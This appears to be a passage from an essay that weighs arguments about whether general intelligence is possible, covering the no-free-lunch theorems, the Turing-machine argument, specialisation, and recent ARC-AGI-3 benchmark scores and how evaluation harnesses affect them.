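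He also used rules for predicting coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. *Laplace's rule* starts at one half and learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), the same formula used by the statistician who could learn from the urn. The table compares the total log loss, in bits, of these two rules and a third that always gives heads a probability of one half, over three sequences of 1,000 flips.

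| Rule | 730 heads | 70 heads | 500 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |

On the sequence that suits the 73% rule, Laplace's rule loses only 5 bits more. On the second sequence it loses about 1,400 bits less. It does slightly worse than guessing on the third, so its large gain on the second comes with small losses on the other two. If the 500 heads strictly alternated with tails, a person would soon notice and lose only a few more bits after that, while Laplace's rule would still lose 1,005 in total. Yudkowsky therefore ranks humans above Laplace's rule in generality, and Solomonoff induction above humans.

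As Yudkowsky says, this ranking depends on which sequences the world tends to produce. If tails were as likely as heads after a thousand heads in a row, the ranking would not hold. His argument shows that "more general" has a clear enough meaning once we assume that the world has some regularity, without specifying which one. Because it relies on that assumption, it doesn't refute the theorem or answer Hume.

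Chollet had also asked what would happen to a human brain in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's motor system might resemble either the fixed 73% rule or a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Such a learner also begins at 73%, but it can adapt to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, so strong assumptions can slow a learner without preventing it from learning. Yudkowsky suggested that adapting would take about a thousand flips, but the learner's estimate would still be 13% by then, and it would need about 10,000 flips to reach 7.7%.

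Chollet took a more careful position in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. He still cited the no-free-lunch theorem, but added that it assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks in our universe don't follow. He used "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for any task that one could practically tackle in our universe, and held that humans have only generality. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They also can't really handle spaces of four or more dimensions.

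Yampolskiy goes further and denies that humans are general. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he lists things that programs have learned to do but unaided people apparently can't, such as working out a password from the sound of typing. But the textbook no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that succeeds wherever some other learner does, so taken literally his standard excludes every machine as well. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could avoid the theorems by choosing among many algorithms, but this doesn't work because the theorems also apply to the combination of the algorithms and the rule for choosing among them.

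### What the theorems leave open

People often mix up three arguments in this dispute. One is that the no-free-lunch theorems make general intelligence impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions that cover anything computable, and they are right that no agent can do well at everything. But they also call a definition by Morris and colleagues infeasible, though it requires only a "wide range of tasks". No version of the theorem rules out such a definition, because a wide range can leave out nearly all possible tasks.

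As Arbital pointed out, the same reasoning would apply to brains. LeCun can accept this, since he denies that people are general. But people can do physics, run hospitals and learn to fly aircraft, so if they are not general, a machine's lack of generality is no reason to expect it to do less. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes a hypothetical AI that produces brilliant scientific papers every few minutes in every field, thinks a thousand times faster than people, and copies itself at will; the theorem does not rule out such an AI.

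If generality depends on the mix of tasks, as *The Relativity of AGI* argues, then so does the truth of the claim that humans aren't general. The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality, but its proof doesn't support this. Suppose an agent counts as general if it fails at no more than 5% of tasks. If we add a task that it always fails, and this task makes up 6% of the new total, the agent no longer qualifies. The proof covers only changes like this one, in which the new task's share is larger than the failure rate we allow. An agent that failed at 1% of tasks would still qualify if the new task made up 2% of the total, because its failure rate would be just under 3%.

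The paper also argues that no program could decide, for every possible agent, whether it is general. But we don't need such a program to judge one agent. If an agent succeeds at all of 1,000 tasks picked at random from the agreed mix, we can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 0.3% of the tasks in that mix.

### Running a program and finding it

Hassabis's argument from Turing machines has the opposite fault, because it makes too many things general. A person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand. If a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move, someone carrying out one step per second needs about 32 years per move. This person can play as well as the program in the Turing-machine sense, but nobody would call them a strong player. A cheap laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, so this property can't explain what is special about a brain.

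Hassabis claimed that such a system can *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than that it can run any program. Taken literally, the claim is false, because Putnam's construction gives, for any learner that a computer can run, a computable sequence that it fails to learn, however much time and memory it has. The claim is more plausible if the data can include instructions. Most people learn long division because somebody shows them the steps, and a system that can follow any instructions can in principle be taught any procedure that someone already knows.

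Somebody still has to find the procedure, and testing every program up to a useful length would take far too long. Practical learners need a way to reach good programs without trying all the others, and the Turing-machine argument doesn't show that brains or AI models have such a way for every task.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They are right about time. But they also say that we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, which is true of every physical system, including an SAI. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts needs a table of about 10¹⁸ bits, unless the rule has a pattern that makes it shorter. A machine with a hundredth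 of that memory can represent almost none of these rules. Nearly all the missing rules are noise, so the count doesn't show whether people are narrow at anything that matters.

LeCun gave a better example in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose someone cut these fibres in a baby and reconnected them in a fixed random order. LeCun is confident that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, because its wiring is suited to neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Nobody has tried this, but his prediction seems likely to be right. The scrambled signal still contains all the information, and a program could probably work out the original order. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so fibres that are often active together are probably neighbours. A computer can compare all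 of the roughly 500 billion pairs of fibres.

The example therefore describes a task with useful structure that one part of the brain can't exploit. Whether it also shows that *people* are narrow depends on whether we count their tools. Yudkowsky argued that the motor cortex might never learn to control eight arms, but people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, or write software to do it. A person could likewise write the program that unscrambles the fibres.

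### Whether finite resources favour specialists

In the remaining argument, Goldfeder and colleagues reason that a system with finite energy will do better by learning a few tasks than by spreading its energy over infinitely many, which would leave each task with an amount approaching zero.

This assumes that tasks share nothing. A child who learns to add in columns can solve any of the 10⁴⁰ problems that add two numbers of up to 20 digits, without dividing her effort among them. The same can be true of tasks that look different. Suppose a hundred office jobs all require the same 50 units of training in language and arithmetic, plus 10 units specific to each job. A hundred specialists who each learn everything separately need 6,000 units in total, while one system that learns the shared part once needs 1,050.

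A narrower version of the argument is correct. The best system for a single task can't be worse at it than the best general system with the same resources, because the general system is one of the candidates. But this doesn't show that the specialist is any better. In practice, the resources are also rarely equal. Many users can share the cost of one general system, so its builders may be able to spend far more on it than anyone would spend on a specialist.

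Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. When they don't, learning one task may make a system worse at another, which is called *negative transfer*. This can happen in a neural network when training on one task raises a weight and training on the other lowers it, leaving a value that suits neither. The network may also lack the capacity to learn both tasks well.

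One remedy is to send each query to a different part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as evidence for specialisation, because these networks are divided internally. But a user still has one system that does many things. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that it makes little practical difference whether we think of a system as a hundred agents or as one, if it acts coherently. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. The disagreement is then much more about how to build a broad system than about whether one can exist.

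Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match it. AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods, and its designers tailored both the network and its training to this one problem. The claim that a more general AI would do worse is plausible, but AlphaFold's success doesn't test it, since nobody compared AlphaFold with a general system that had the same resources and data.

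TabPFN is a modest counterexample because, on small tables, it did better on average than methods trained separately on each table. Training across many tasks probably helps most when a task has little data of its own, and least when it has plenty of data and a clear measure of success, as protein folding does.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish specialised knowledge from specialised focus. They accept that methods that rely on more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started without any human games and had a simpler design than its predecessor, AlphaGo, which had learned from a large number of human games. But AlphaGo Zero still played only Go. Engineers may therefore need to know less and less about a field to build a good system for it, even if the best system still works only in that field.

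### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the player many regard as the greatest in chess history is good only by human standards, because ordinary computers can run programs that beat him easily. They argue that humans in general are bad at chess, and that we don't notice because we compare people with one another.

This is good evidence that practice can't take a human brain beyond a certain level at a task that requires searching millions of positions. It is also a reason not to assume that human performance is close to the best possible. It is weaker evidence that Carlsen isn't "objectively" good, because by the same test today's best program would become bad at chess as soon as a better one appeared.

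The chess example concerns only one task, so it shows nothing about breadth. Someone could be mediocre at ten thousand things and still be far more general than a program that is perfect at one. Carlsen can also drive a car and learn a language, while a chess program can only play chess. This is why Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue a very low score for universal intelligence. To show that people are narrow, one would have to count the important tasks they can't learn to do adequately.

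Hassabis's reply, that people invented chess in the first place, concerns breadth. But his examples, chess and the 747, took many people many centuries to develop, and no single person could build an airliner. They show how much human brains can do together, with writing, tools and accumulated knowledge, but not that each brain is as general as the whole civilisation.

### How broad current systems are

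In early 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that large language models already have general intelligence. As Erika Johnson of the university explains, they define it as more than superficial competence in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or universality, because no individual human has either. People still count as generally intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

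Chen and colleagues judge models by three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in one Turing test people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The second includes achieving gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and conclude that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. LeCun could accept that conclusion and infer that neither humans nor current models have general intelligence.

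A more serious objection at the time was that these models couldn't learn some things that people pick up easily. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is a set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players have to explore each game, work out how it works and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. With software written by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

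Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the test, and the Standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. On another harness, which used OpenAI's methods for managing a model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%.

Astra's score of 62.7% depends on how many actions it took, so it isn't the share of games it solved. The score for each level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 1. If Astra had solved every level with 26% more actions than the human, it would have scored about 63%. The human standard is also demanding, because it is the second-best of ten first-time players. A person who needed 50% more actions than that would score 44%.

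More recent scores are higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* includes these from October and November 2026. In the two older benchmarks in the table, the player sees a few examples of a pattern and has to give the next case.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
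| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The top three systems now learn these games about as efficiently as a good human player, so the objection from ARC-AGI-3 no longer applies to them. The bottom three show that success at one kind of puzzle needn't carry over to another. Inkling 2 Small is good at inferring patterns from examples but can do almost nothing when it has to explore. One system's breadth therefore doesn't guarantee that another with similar scores on the older tests is also broad.

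Scores above 97% also can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7% unless they come from the same harness, since the harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which according to OpenAI had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics but did badly on these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the score was 38.3%, compared with an official 7.8%. (That is nearly five times as high, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title must refer to another comparison.)

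Chollet responded that general-purpose settings available to every user are fair, while software designed for the benchmark isn't. This is a sensible rule for a test of generality. A person taking the test can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and if a model isn't allowed to, the test measures something other than its ability to learn.

A high score may also reflect training on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results fit the view that its new skill was partly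 specialised, though they don't show what Anthropic trained it on.

Astra is also very strong in mathematics, with gaps elsewhere. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, it scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

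The OSWorld score also bears on an argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make against language models. These models produce their output one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error, a task of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. A success rate of 72.6% over 1,000 steps would require an uncorrected error rate of about 0.03% per step. So either the models now make very few errors or, as seems more likely, they detect and correct many of them, which the formula doesn't account for.
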